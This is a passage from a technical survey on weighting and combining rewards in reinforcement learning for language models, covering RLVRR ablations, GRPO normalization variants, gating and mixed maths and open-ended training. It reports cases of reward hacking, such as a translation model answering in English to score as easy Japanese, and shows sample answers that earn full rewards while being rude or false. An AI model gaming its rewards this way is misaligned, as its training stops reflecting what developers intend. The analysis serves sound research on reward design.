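RLVRR, which weights content and style equally, scored 2.3 points higher than the reward model on Qwen2.5-3B. Jiang and colleagues also retrained Qwen2.5-3B with parts of the RLVRR reward removed or replaced. These runs are the most direct evidence on what a reward should take from a reference and how to weight each part.

### Removing parts of RLVRR

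The average in the last column also includes MT-Bench. The rows that change the keywords keep the style reward.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | IFEval | FollowBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.8 | 6.5 | 22.0 | 12.4 | 9.6 |
| Full RLVRR | 23.7 | 35.3 | 37.7 | 51.2 | 31.1 |
| Style only | 9.6 | 10.2 | 28.6 | 35.5 | 18.1 |
| Content only | 19.6 | 28.5 | 36.6 | 50.1 | 28.3 |
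| Style checks unweighted | 22.2 | 35.0 | 36.2 | 48.6 | 29.9 |
| Keywords extracted in one step | 22.6 | 35.3 | 34.3 | 51.3 | 30.2 |
| Random keywords (15% of words) | 19.0 | 32.4 | 32.9 | 43.7 | 27.0 |
| TF-IDF keywords (15%) | 19.6 | 31.3 | 33.3 | 45.5 | 27.4 |
| TF-IDF keywords (30%) | 19.4 | 30.5 | 32.7 | 45.9 | 27.2 |

The content reward alone achieves most of the full method's gain, 18.7 of 21.5 points, while the style reward alone achieves 8.5. The separate gains add up to more than 21.5, so the two rewards partly teach the model the same things, probably including how to finish an answer at a sensible length.

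Without the style reward, the model scores 28.3, slightly below the 28.8 of the model trained with a reward model, so RLVRR's lead at this size depends on the style reward. Style adds 4.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.8 on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge picks the better response, but only 1.1 each on IFEval and FollowBench. The small IFEval gain seems odd because the style checks test length and formatting, as do many IFEval instructions. Perhaps the checks mainly teach the model GPT-4o-mini's usual layout, which LLM judges rate highly, and do little to help it follow unusual layout instructions. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length but not for headings or bold text, so it's hard to say how much of the gain a human reader would notice.

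The choice of keywords matters less than whether keywords are used at all. With random words from the reference, excluding common ones such as "the", the model scores 27.0, which is 8.9 points above style alone. GPT-4o-mini's choice of keywords adds another 4.1 points. TF-IDF, a formula that favors words that are frequent in one text and rare in others, hardly beats random choice. Jiang and colleagues conclude from the last row that extra keywords make things worse, but a difference of 0.2 points is too small to support that.

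Listing the key points before extracting keywords adds 0.9 points, mostly from IFEval, and weighting the style checks adds 1.2. Each score averages three runs, but the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied, so effects of about a point are uncertain. The results come from one small base model that could barely answer chat prompts before training. A model already trained as an assistant lays out its answers well and might gain less from a style reward.

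The experiments test only three proportions (all content, all style and an even split), so they don't show whether 70% content would do better than 50%. One hint is that the style reward levels off after about 60 training steps while the content reward keeps rising slowly, so by then the model has learned most of what it can from the style checks.

### What the checks miss

The kidney example shows what each part of the reward can't detect. Each response below gets a perfect reward of 1 from the keyword lists and the three style checks in the RLVRR example.

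| Problem | Response |
|---|---|
| Tone | The small cyst on your kidney is not cancer and does not need treatment, so stop wasting our time. |
| Argument | The small cyst on your kidney is not cancer because it is Tuesday, so you do not need treatment. |
| Negation | We cannot say that the small cyst on your kidney is not cancer, or that it does not need treatment. |
| False statement | The small cyst is not cancer, but your kidney is failing. You do not need treatment, because none would work. |

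The style checks don't measure tone, argument or accuracy. The keyword lists can catch a missing "not", but they miss a negation placed earlier in the sentence and a false claim built around the right words. They also miss the rude tone, because the rude answer contains every keyword.

No choice of weights can penalize these faults, because every response in the table has full marks on both parts.

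### How GRPO changes the chosen weights

When two responses have different strengths, the weights can determine which of them training reinforces. The longer accurate answer about the cyst scored 0.72 on content and 0.6 on style, and the dangerous one scored 0.5 on content and 1 on style. The table shows their total rewards as the content weight rises, with the rest of the weight on style.

| Content weight | Longer accurate answer | Dangerous answer |
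|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The ranking flips where the weighted gain in content equals the weighted loss in style. The gaps are 0.22 for content and 0.4 for style, so this happens at a content weight of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.22) ≈ 0.645.

Within a GRPO group, a component's influence also depends on how much its scores vary. Let $w_c$ and $w_s$ be the weights, and $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_s$ the standard deviations of content and style within the group. Let $z_c$ and $z_s$ be the number of standard deviations by which a rollout lies above the group's mean on each. Substituting the weighted sum into the formula for the advantage gives

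$$A = \frac{w_c\sigma_c}{\sigma}\,z_c + \frac{w_s\sigma_s}{\sigma}\,z_s$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the total reward:

$$\sigma^2 = w_c^2\sigma_c^2 + w_s^2\sigma_s^2 + 2\rho\,w_c w_s\sigma_c\sigma_s$$

and ρ is the correlation between content and style. Each component's pull on the update is its weight times its spread.

Suppose the weights are equal, the components are uncorrelated, and the standard deviations are 0.05 for content and 0.25 for style. Then

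$$\sigma^2 = 0.25 \times 0.0025 + 0.25 \times 0.0625 = 0.000625 + 0.015625 = 0.01625$$

Style accounts for 0.015625/0.01625 ≈ 96% of the variance, and the advantage is about $0.20\,z_c + 0.98\,z_s$. A rollout with unusually good layout therefore gains much more than one with unusually good content. For both components to have equal influence, content would need five times the weight of style, or 0.83 against 0.17.

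*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. When rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between one reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. The paper proves the same for Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The imbalance arises when the trainer adds rewards with different spreads. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) explains that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't cause it, because the division rescales every advantage in the group by the same factor. In one of that paper's examples, a reward with a large numerical range accounts for 91% of the total variance.

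The standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.25 are illustrative, but style could easily vary more than content early in RLVRR training. Failing one style check can lower the style reward by 0.4, while the content reward averages over several key points. Once nearly every rollout passes the style checks, style's standard deviation shrinks. If it falls from 0.25 to 0.025 while content's stays the same, style's share of the variance drops from 96% to 20%. The same fixed weights would then favor style early in training and content later.

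If all rollouts for a prompt have equal content scores, only style varies, and the formula reduces to $A = z_s$. The style weight then has no effect, because halving it halves both the reward differences and the standard deviation that GRPO divides them by.

This may help explain a result from NVIDIA's *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 7B reasoning model on maths with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Under GRPO, cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME problems by less than half a percentage point. The share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in difficulty, since the model learns to write short answers much sooner than to solve hard problems. But on a hard problem every rollout may be wrong, and then the length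 weight cancels out.

### Normalizing each reward separately

A natural remedy is to put each reward on the same scale before adding them. Ichihara and colleagues' method, MO-GRPO, and Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, both compute a separate advantage for each reward within the group and then add the advantages:

$$A = w_c z_c + w_s z_s$$

MO-GRPO uses equal weights, while GDPO lets the trainer choose them. GDPO also rescales the result across the batch so that adding rewards doesn't make the updates larger. In the example where style supplied 96% of the variance, each component would now supply half if the weights were equal.

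Liu and colleagues also argue that adding rewards before normalizing them loses information. With two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards, if the worse rollout passes neither check, GRPO gives advantages of +0.71 and −0.71 whether the better rollout passes one check or both. GDPO doubles these to +1.41 and −1.41 when the better rollout passes both. *BalCapRL* (2026), which applies separate normalization to image captions, includes a proof that GRPO can't distinguish rollouts with the same total reward but different strengths. This matters only if the trainer cares about something other than the total.

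Ichihara and colleagues rewarded English–Japanese translations for accuracy and readability, which is close to RLVRR's split between content and style. They measured accuracy with BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference, and readability with a formula for Japanese. Under GRPO, a Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to answer in English, which scored as very easy Japanese under the formula. GPT-4o-mini judged its output better than the untrained model's in only 35.6% of cases, compared with 68.8% after MO-GRPO training.

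Fixing the faulty reward helped almost as much as normalizing it. In a similar English–Chinese experiment, 68.7% of the GRPO-trained model's translations were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for answers in the wrong language reduced GRPO's rate to 1.2%. GPT-4o-mini then preferred the GRPO model's output 71.5% of the time and the MO-GRPO model's 74.0% of the time. Scaling each reward by a fixed mean and standard deviation, estimated in advance, also prevented the problem.

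The results on general instructions are harder to interpret. Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that favors long answers with a reward for matching the reference's length. GRPO raised a Qwen model's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. The team considers this the right outcome when two rewards conflict, but it could equally mean that the rewards cancelled out and the model learned very little.

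Liu and colleagues report that GDPO did moderately better than GRPO on tool calling, where a model has to write correctly formatted calls to other software. A 1.5B model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO, against 30.2% with GRPO, and its formatting also improved. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) reports less consistent results with the same base model and a different test. With three rewards, GDPO scored higher than GRPO on new prompts (0.446 against 0.397), but GRPO's scores varied widely between runs. With two or four rewards, GRPO did as well or slightly better.

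Olaleye and colleagues also show a drawback of normalizing each reward separately. Dividing a reward by its standard deviation in the group, σ, effectively multiplies its weight by 1/σ for that prompt, whether σ is small because of the reward's scale or because the model has mastered it. For example, their length reward varies by at most 0.15 among acceptable responses, but GDPO magnifies these differences until they count as much as a difference in accuracy.

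*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection with a group of four rollouts. One reward has nearly levelled off, with only ±0.05 of noise remaining. Normalizing the rewards separately turns this noise into ±1.41, close to the 1.73 it gives a real difference on the other reward, and the wrong rollout ranks first. RLVRR's style reward also levels off, so GDPO could keep giving it half the influence after most useful differences have gone. A plain sum would reduce that influence automatically.

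Separate normalization is therefore appropriate if equal weights are meant to give style and content equal influence on the update, because GRPO's plain sum does not do this. If equal weights instead mean that a point of style is worth a point of content, the plain sum already follows them, as Olaleye and colleagues point out, and separate normalization is not an improvement.

With separate normalization and equal weights, the longer accurate answer about the cyst still has the lowest advantage in the earlier group of three, below the dangerous answer. The group's standard deviations are 0.20 for content and 0.19 for style, so rescaling changes little.

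Hu and colleagues keep the weighted sum and change only what GRPO divides it by. Their method, CorrGRPO, replaces the standard deviation with the square root of the sum of all pairwise correlations, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. For two uncorrelated rewards, the divisor is √2 whatever their spreads, so the chosen weights still apply to the raw scores and small differences stay small. They tested CorrGRPO on programming with seven rewards, including one for structural similarity to a reference program. A 7B model's average pass rate was 51.5% with CorrGRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. On three smaller models, GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 points of each other, and CorrGRPO scored 0.8 to 2.2 points higher than both.

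### Rewards that measure the same thing

Correlation between rewards changes their influence too. After separate normalization, the covariance between reward k and the weighted sum is

$$w_k + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j\,\rho_{jk}$$

*EAPO* (2026), a method for open-ended question answering, sums four rewards: a format check, ROUGE-L overlap with the reference, another model's score for relevance to the reference, and an LLM judge's score. The overlap and relevance scores both measure similarity to the same text, so they probably rise and fall together. If each had a weight of 0.25 and their correlation were 0.8, each would have a covariance of 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.45 with the total. An uncorrelated format check with the same weight would have a covariance of 0.25.

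Olaleye and colleagues tried whitening, which removes the correlations between rewards before adding them. With three or four rewards, this raised the training reward by almost 4% over GDPO, but accuracy on new prompts didn't improve. Whitening also gives the less important of two rewards a negative weight if their correlation is above $2ab/(a^2 + b^2)$, where a > b are their original weights. In a maths experiment with weights of 1.0 for accuracy and 0.3 for format, the limit was 0.55 and the correlation was about 0.98. The average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 as the model learned to leave out the requested format, so it is safer to merge rewards that measure nearly the same thing.

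### Letting style count only when the content passes

Gating makes one reward depend on another. Applied to RLVRR, it would pay the style reward only when the content reward reaches a threshold t:

$$r = \begin{cases} w_c r_c + w_s r_s & \text{if } r_c \geq t \\ w_c r_c & \text{if } r_c < t \end{cases}$$

With equal weights and a threshold of 0.6, the dangerous answer about the cyst loses its style reward, and its score falls from 0.75 to 0.25. The longer accurate answer still scores 0.66. The gate lets one serious fault outweigh good layout, much as the judge could under Gunjal and colleagues' implicit grading.

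Liu and colleagues gated the length reward in their maths experiment, giving it only for correct answers. Their 7B model solved 55.4% of AIME problems before training.

| Training | AIME accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no gate | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GDPO, no gate | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, gate | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, gate | 57.7 | 12.3 |

Without the gate, the model lost accuracy as its answers got shorter. The gate recovered most of the loss under GRPO, and under GDPO it raised accuracy above its starting point, but more answers ran over the limit. The gate also made the weights more useful: with it, lowering the length weight steadily increased the share of long answers.

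*H²R* (2026) reports a similar effect for maths training with hints. A wrong answer gets 0, while a correct one gets 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for its working. This strict gate gave 45.65% accuracy, compared with 41.30% for a softer gate and 39.13% for no gate. Those percentages match 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46, so the strict gate's lead may be only two or three problems.

A gate can also open gradually. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, multiplies the secondary rewards by f·σ(f), where f scores the answer's correctness from 0 to 1 and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The multiplier is 0.05 when f is 0.1, 0.31 when f is 0.5 and 0.73 when f is 1. If f is the content score and the gated style reward is added to it, the longer accurate answer gets 0.72 + 0.49 × 0.6 ≈ 1.01 and the dangerous one gets 0.5 + 0.31 × 1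 ≈ 0.81. This also correctly ranks the accurate answer higher, without a threshold where a tiny change in content adds the whole style reward.

For some open-ended tasks, form has to come before content. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes training a model to write small web applications. Checks on the format and on whether the code should run take precedence over the rubric score, because an application that doesn't run is useless even if the idea behind it is good.

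The gate in maths works because a program can check whether the answer is right. A keyword score is a much weaker test. The four flawed responses in the earlier table all have perfect content scores, so they would pass any gate. A threshold set too high would withhold the style reward from most rollouts early in training, when the model has the most to learn about layout. Gating also makes the two rewards correlated, since both are low whenever the content fails, and this was the main source of the correlations in Olaleye and colleagues' experiments.

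### Weights that change during training

If style levels off after 60 steps, a fixed weight may suit only part of the run. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) add a mathematical argument against fixed weights. Suppose training could produce three policies, with content and style scores of (0.9, 0.3), (0.3, 0.9) and (0.55, 0.55). For any weights that sum to 1, one of the first two has a weighted score of at least 0.6, while the balanced policy always has 0.55. No fixed weighted sum would favor the balanced policy, even if the developer wants it.

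Their method learns the weights from gradients, the directions in which each objective would change the model's parameters. After each step it updates the weight of objective i by

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i \exp\left(\frac{\eta}{\mu}\, g_i \cdot \sum_k g_k\right)$$

and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Here $g_i$ is the gradient for objective i, and η and μ control the speed of change. An objective gains weight if its own gradient is large or if improving it also improves the others.

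Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Conciseness was the easiest to learn, and its weight soon fell from a third to about a fifth, with most of the difference going to accuracy. With GRPO, the best models trained with changing weights averaged 83.6% accuracy and 650 tokens per response, while fixed weights gave 83.0% to 83.6% and 831 to 861 tokens. Changing the weights made answers shorter and slightly clearer, but not more accurate.

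Another of their methods helps show how much of this could be chance. It keeps the developer's weights and multiplies all rewards by a common factor, which is larger after a step that reaches a better trade-off. Standard GRPO should cancel this factor because it divides by the standard deviation, but the GRPO results still differed from those with fixed weights by up to 82 tokens and 1.8 points of accuracy. The 180-token reduction from learned weights is well above 82 tokens, but small differences in accuracy could also be chance.

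Computing a gradient for every objective also slows training. In He and colleagues' tests with two rewards, each training step took about 2.6 to 2.9 times as long. Their alternative, SAW, adds less than 3% to the step time. It calculates each reward's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and weights the reward by its share of the sum of these coefficients. For example, if content has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, its coefficient is 0.2. If style has reached a mean of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05, its coefficient is 0.056. Content then gets 0.2/0.256 ≈ 78% of the weight.

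This doesn't require knowing in advance which reward the model will learn first. On He and colleagues' tool-calling task, correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps and format improved later, the reverse of the order in RLVRR. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) likewise shifts weight away from rewards that have levelled off. Without that adjustment, its method is the same as GDPO.

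He and colleagues also tested SAW on summaries of Reddit posts, with a Gemini model scoring quality and conciseness, each out of 10. The 1.5B model's total was 14.7 before training, 18.2 with GRPO and 18.8 with GDPO. Adding SAW raised the GRPO total to 18.8 and the GDPO total to 19.1. Changing the weights under GRPO helped as much as normalizing the rewards separately, though the same model gave the scores in training and testing.

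None of these statistics measures how important a reward is. A coefficient of variation can be high because the model still has much to learn or because the score is noisy, and neither is a reason to value layout over accuracy. SAW lets developers multiply its weights by their own priorities, so they still have to decide how much style should count. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects to combining the rewards at all. It argues that adding advantages still implicitly weights the rewards, even after separate normalization, and that conflicting rewards continue to pull the same parameters in different directions.

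## Training on verifiable and open-ended tasks together

Rewards can also conflict when they apply to different prompts. A developer usually wants one model that can add the numbers from 1 to 40 and explain a cyst to a worried patient. The simplest plan is to train on both kinds of prompt in one run, with a separate grader for each, such as a program for the sum and RLVRR or a reward model for the explanation. Each response then has only one grader, but training on any response changes the parameters that the model uses for both tasks.

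### What each prompt contributes to the update

Suppose a batch has four prompts with eight rollouts each, scored on very different scales.

| Prompt | Grader | Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard sum | Program | Two at 1, six at 0 | 0.433 | +1.73, −0.58 |
| Easy sum | Program | Eight at 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Worried patient | RLVRR | Four at 0.75, four at 0.66 | 0.045 | +1, −1 |
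| Condolence letter | Reward model | Four at 15, four at 9 | 3 | +1, −1 |

GRPO computes advantages within each prompt's group, so rewards for different tasks don't need to be on the same scale. A gap of 6 points between letters counts no more than a gap of 0.09 between explanations.

The easy sum, however, contributes nothing. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula in which, under simplifying assumptions, the expected squared size of a group's gradient is proportional to its average squared advantage. With GRPO, this average is 1 for any group whose rewards differ and 0 for a tied group. Maths therefore supplies half the prompts in this batch but only a third of the total across groups. If 44% of maths groups are tied, as Bay and Yearick estimated for groups of eight, and no open-ended groups are, maths supplies 0.56/1.56 ≈ 36% of the total in an evenly split batch.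 Its share falls further as the policy masters the problems, unless the trainer replaces tied groups with new maths prompts.

The variant Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so reward scales matter again. The squared advantages would add up to 1.5 for the hard sum, 0.016 for the patient and 72 for the letter, so the letter would account for 98% of the total.

PPO has the same problem because it compares each reward with a second network's prediction, not with other rollouts. If that network predicts 0.6 for a correct maths response, the advantage is 0.4. If it predicts 8 for a letter that the reward model scores at 12, the advantage is 4, ten times as large. Normalizing advantages across the whole batch doesn't help, because it shrinks both by the same factor. Yin and colleagues, who used PPO, divided the reward model's scores by 20 when a verifier scored the other prompts.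 This would reduce the letter's advantage to 0.2. A fixed divisor works only while the spread of scores stays roughly constant.

### RLVRR with maths problems

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 prompts per run, varying both the prompt mix and the rewards. In the table, the maths average covers six tests, and the open-ended average covers the five benchmarks from their main results.

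| Training | Maths | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 9.6 |
| 10,000 maths, program | 51.9 | 22.6 |
| 10,000 maths, RLVRR | 51.1 | 25.3 |
| 10,000 open-ended, RLVRR | 49.8 | 31.1 |
| 5,000 maths, program; 5,000 open-ended, RLVRR | 51.9 | 30.7 |
| 5,000 maths, program; 5,000 open-ended, reward model | 50.4 | 28.2 |
| Alibaba's own assistant version | 51.4 | 29.3 |

With RLVRR, training on an even mix of maths and open-ended prompts matches maths-only training on maths and comes within 0.4 points of open-ended-only training on open-ended tasks. Training on one kind of prompt also improves results on the other. Open-ended prompts alone raise maths scores by 3.7 points, compared with 5.8 for maths prompts alone. Maths prompts alone raise open-ended scores by 13.0 points, compared with 21.5 for open-ended prompts alone. Part of these gains probably comes from the base model learning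 to finish its answers.

The tie on maths depends on one test, Minerva Math, which has only 272 problems. The mixed model leads the maths-only model by 3.3 points on that test but trails it on the other five, by 2.7 points on OlympiadBench and by 0.5 or less on the rest. Without Minerva Math, the mixed model would be about 0.7 points behind on average, which is still a small loss compared with its gain of 8 points on open-ended tasks.

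Jiang and colleagues conclude that RLVRR is more compatible with reasoning tasks than a reward model is. The open-ended scores don't support this, because RLVRR leads by almost the same margin after mixed training (2.5 points) as after training on open-ended prompts alone (2.3). Mixed training lowers the open-ended score by about half a point with either reward. On maths, RLVRR leads by 1.5 points, and more than half of that lead comes from the Minerva benchmark.

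No run used 5,000 maths prompts alone, so it is unclear whether the open-ended half helped with maths or the maths-only run had more problems than it needed.

### A reward model on one half or both

Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts per run. Their mixed runs used half verifiable prompts and half chat prompts. In one mixed run the reward model scored both halves, and in the other two a verifier scored the verifiable half. The table includes two of their unmixed runs for comparison.

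| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Program | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Maths and chat | Reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Maths and chat | Program; reward model | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Web and chat | Verifier model; reward model | 77.6 | 11.4 | 43.6 | 72.9 |

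Checking the maths answers with a program, instead of scoring them with the reward model, raised the MATH500 score from 78.6 to 81.0 and lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 54.0 to 46.5. The maths gain could easily be chance, because when the team repeated the reward-model-only run with a different random seed, the new run scored 80.6 on MATH500, two problems short of 81.0, and 14.4 on AIME. The AlpacaEval 2 loss is less likely to be chance, because the repeat scored 52.5, still 6 points above the run with the program.

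One likely cause of the loss is that the program checks only the final answer, while the reward model also rewards a clear explanation. The reward model also did better on AlpacaEval 2 when the team trained on maths prompts alone. Scaling may also have contributed, because the team divided the reward model's scores by 20 only in the runs that also used a verifier. Replacing the maths reward therefore also changed the weight of the chat half. The comparison can't fully isolate the effect of the maths reward without runs that use other divisors, although Yin and colleagues describe it as doing so.

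Mixing in maths also seems to harm chat less than the drop from 61.2 to 46.5 suggests. The mixed run sampled about 30,700 chat responses, half as many as the chat-only run. In a separate experiment, Yin and colleagues trained a model on about 3,000 chat prompts alone, which also came to about 30,700 responses. It scored 46.4, almost the same as the mixed model, which had an equal amount of maths training as well. These are single runs, but they suggest that the mixed model lost points because it trained on fewer chat responses rather than because the maths interfered.

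### One reward after the other

A trainer can also apply the two rewards in separate stages. Yin and colleagues used 5,000 prompts in each stage and started the second stage from the final model of the first.

| First stage | Second stage | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, program | Chat, reward model | 83.2 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Web, verifier model | Chat, reward model | 80.0 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
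| Chat, reward model | Maths, program | 80.4 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Chat, reward model | Web, verifier model | 79.6 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

The scores give little sign that the second training stage undid the first. MATH500 was higher when maths came first, and AlpacaEval 2 was higher when chat came first. The clearest loss came from training on maths after chat, which lowered AlpacaEval 2 from 61.2 to 52.2. Training on web questions after chat lowered it by less than a point.

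Training on maths first also limited the model's later gains from chat prompts. After the same chat training, the base model scored 61.2 on AlpacaEval 2, while the maths-trained model scored only 48.8. Their Arena-Hard scores were similar (79.4 and 80.3), so the problem may be one that affects AlpacaEval 2's judgements but doesn't appear in responses to Arena-Hard's technical prompts.

The staged models had twice as much training as the mixed ones, so their higher MATH500 and Arena-Hard scores don't show that training in stages works better than mixing the tasks.

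### Why the two studies differ

Both studies found that a single training run can keep most of the gains on both kinds of task, and that training only by checking maths answers leaves a model well behind on open-ended tasks. Both also found that maths prompts help more with open-ended tasks when the reward covers more than the final answer. When Jiang and colleagues scored maths responses with RLVRR instead of the program, the open-ended average rose by 2.7 points and the maths average fell by 0.8.

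Halving the open-ended prompts lowered Jiang and colleagues' five-benchmark average by 0.4 points, while Yin and colleagues' scores fell by 7 to 15 points on AlpacaEval 2 and about 3 on Arena-Hard. Averaging may hide part of the loss in Jiang and colleagues' runs, because a 5-point drop on AlpacaEval 2 would lower their average by only 1. Their mixed run also had more variety, with 5,000 different open-ended prompts in a single pass, while Yin and colleagues used about 2,500 chat prompts in 15 passes. GRPO balanced the rewards automatically in Jiang and colleagues' run, whereas Yin and colleagues' result depends on dividing by 20.

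The results also conflict on how the reward model affects maths. Jiang and colleagues' mix with a reward model scored 1.5 points below maths-only training, while Yin and colleagues' scored 1.2 points above it on MATH500. With gaps this small, chance is the simplest explanation. The reward model can't explain the difference, because both teams used the same one. Tied maths groups could matter, since they reduce the influence of maths under GRPO but not under PPO. If they were the cause, though, Jiang and colleagues' mix with RLVRR should also have scored lower than maths-only training, and it did not.

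### A verdict and a graded score on the same prompt

A trainer can also give one response both kinds of reward. On a maths problem that every rollout gets wrong, a graded score can still favor the more promising attempts. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, propose a method called HERO that keeps the program's verdict in charge. It sorts the rollouts into right and wrong, then spreads each set over a narrow band according to the reward model:

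$$\hat r = \begin{cases} 1 - \beta + 2\beta s & \text{if the program accepts the answer} \\ -\alpha + 2\alpha s & \text{if the program rejects it} \end{cases}$$

Here s is the reward model's score, rescaled among rollouts with the same verdict so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. With α and β at 0.05, right answers get rewards from 0.95 to 1.05 and wrong ones from −0.05 to 0.05.

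Suppose two of eight rollouts reach the correct answer, 820, and the reward model's scores for the wrong ones are evenly spaced. The right answers get advantages of +1.84 and +1.61, and the wrong ones get between −0.46 and −0.69. The program alone would give +1.73 to each right answer and −0.58 to each wrong one, so the reward model changes the advantages only slightly.

If all eight answers are wrong, the advantages depend only on the reward model's scores. When those scores are evenly spaced, the advantages run from −1.53 to +1.53, so the highest-scoring wrong answer is reinforced nearly as strongly as a right answer in the other group. Narrowing the band doesn't weaken this reinforcement, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and α cancels.

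HERO's other component multiplies all rewards for a prompt by a common weight, which is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. Standard GRPO would cancel this weight too, so it can work only if the trainer applies it after normalization or doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Tao and colleagues report that the weight improved scores by 1.2 points on tests that a program can check.

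Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on 2,000 maths problems at a time. In the table, the first number in each cell is the average on four tests that a program can check. The second is the average on two tests with awkward answer formats, where GPT-4o compared each response with the stored answer.

| Training problems | Reward model | Program | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
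| Hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Half of each | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO scores highest throughout. On one of the hard-to-check tests it scored 73.2, while plain weighted sums of the two rewards, tried with three different weightings, scored between 60.2 and 61.4, about the same as the program alone. HERO's lead over the reward model is smallest after training on hard-to-check problems. The program rejects many correct answers on these problems, so the reward model often has to rank the whole group by itself. Even the hard-to-check problems have one right answer, so these results are little evidence of how well HERO would work for writing advice or letters.

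G3PO, Pronesti and colleagues' method, uses only the order of the rollouts. It ranks right answers above wrong ones and breaks ties with a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution. The best of G rollouts gets an advantage of +2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced:

$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4(\rho_i - 1)}{G - 1}$$

where $\rho_i$ is the rollout's rank. The table shows the average over seven maths benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with one training run per row.

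| Reward | Average |
|---|---|
| Program only | 37.4 |
| Process reward model only | 36.4 |
| Weighted sum, 20% program | 36.0 |
| Weighted sum, 50% program | 37.5 |
| Weighted sum, 80% program | 39.5 |
| GDPO | 37.6 |
| G3PO | 42.1 |

G3PO gives every right answer a higher advantage than every wrong one, but it can still reinforce wrong answers. If two of eight rollouts are right, the two best wrong ones rank third and fourth and get advantages of +0.86 and +0.29, whereas HERO would give both a negative advantage. Pronesti and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking also makes the program's mistakes more harmful. A correct answer that the program rejects ranks below every accepted one, however good its steps. With a weighted sum, the graded score could partly make up for the error.

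They also tested models trained on multiple-choice medical questions by having them write open-ended answers to 2,242 prompts from Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset. Claude Opus 5 graded the answers against rubrics. Training with G3PO gave a score of 48.1%, compared with 45.4% for the program's reward alone and 19.1% for the process reward model's alone. These scores suggest that the advantage of combining the rewards can carry over to open-ended answers, but without a score for the untrained model, they don't show whether training improved those answers.

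The graded score can also come from references. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes training a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the policy's responses from human demonstrations. The discriminator rewards responses that resemble the demonstrations, and a gate combines this reward with a verifier's. In three domains, the method matched RLVR's accuracy gains while bringing the style of the responses closer to the demonstrations. The discriminator has to keep learning as the policy changes, which makes training less stable than with fixed keywords.

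Some prompts are only partly checkable, such as a request for a persuasive letter that must mention three facts. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier et al., 2026) splits each prompt into a checklist, has a language model check each item, and uses the results as a graded reward. This raised IFEval scores by up to 11.1 points without any rule-based reward in training. Partial credit gives the policy more to learn from than a single pass-or-fail score, but it can reward an incomplete answer.

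### What developers report doing

Yin and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 as production systems that combine verifiable rewards with reward models. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only at the end of training because it feared reward hacking, not because the tasks interfered with each other. Production systems also use references. Step 3.5 Flash, for example, was trained with references as fixed standards for comparison.

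NVIDIA's reports on its open Nemotron models show a move from separate stages to joint training. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes the company's first run on all its training environments at once, though RLHF was a separate step. Each environment is a set of tasks with its own grader. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), scores on a wide range of reasoning and agent benchmarks rose steadily during that run.

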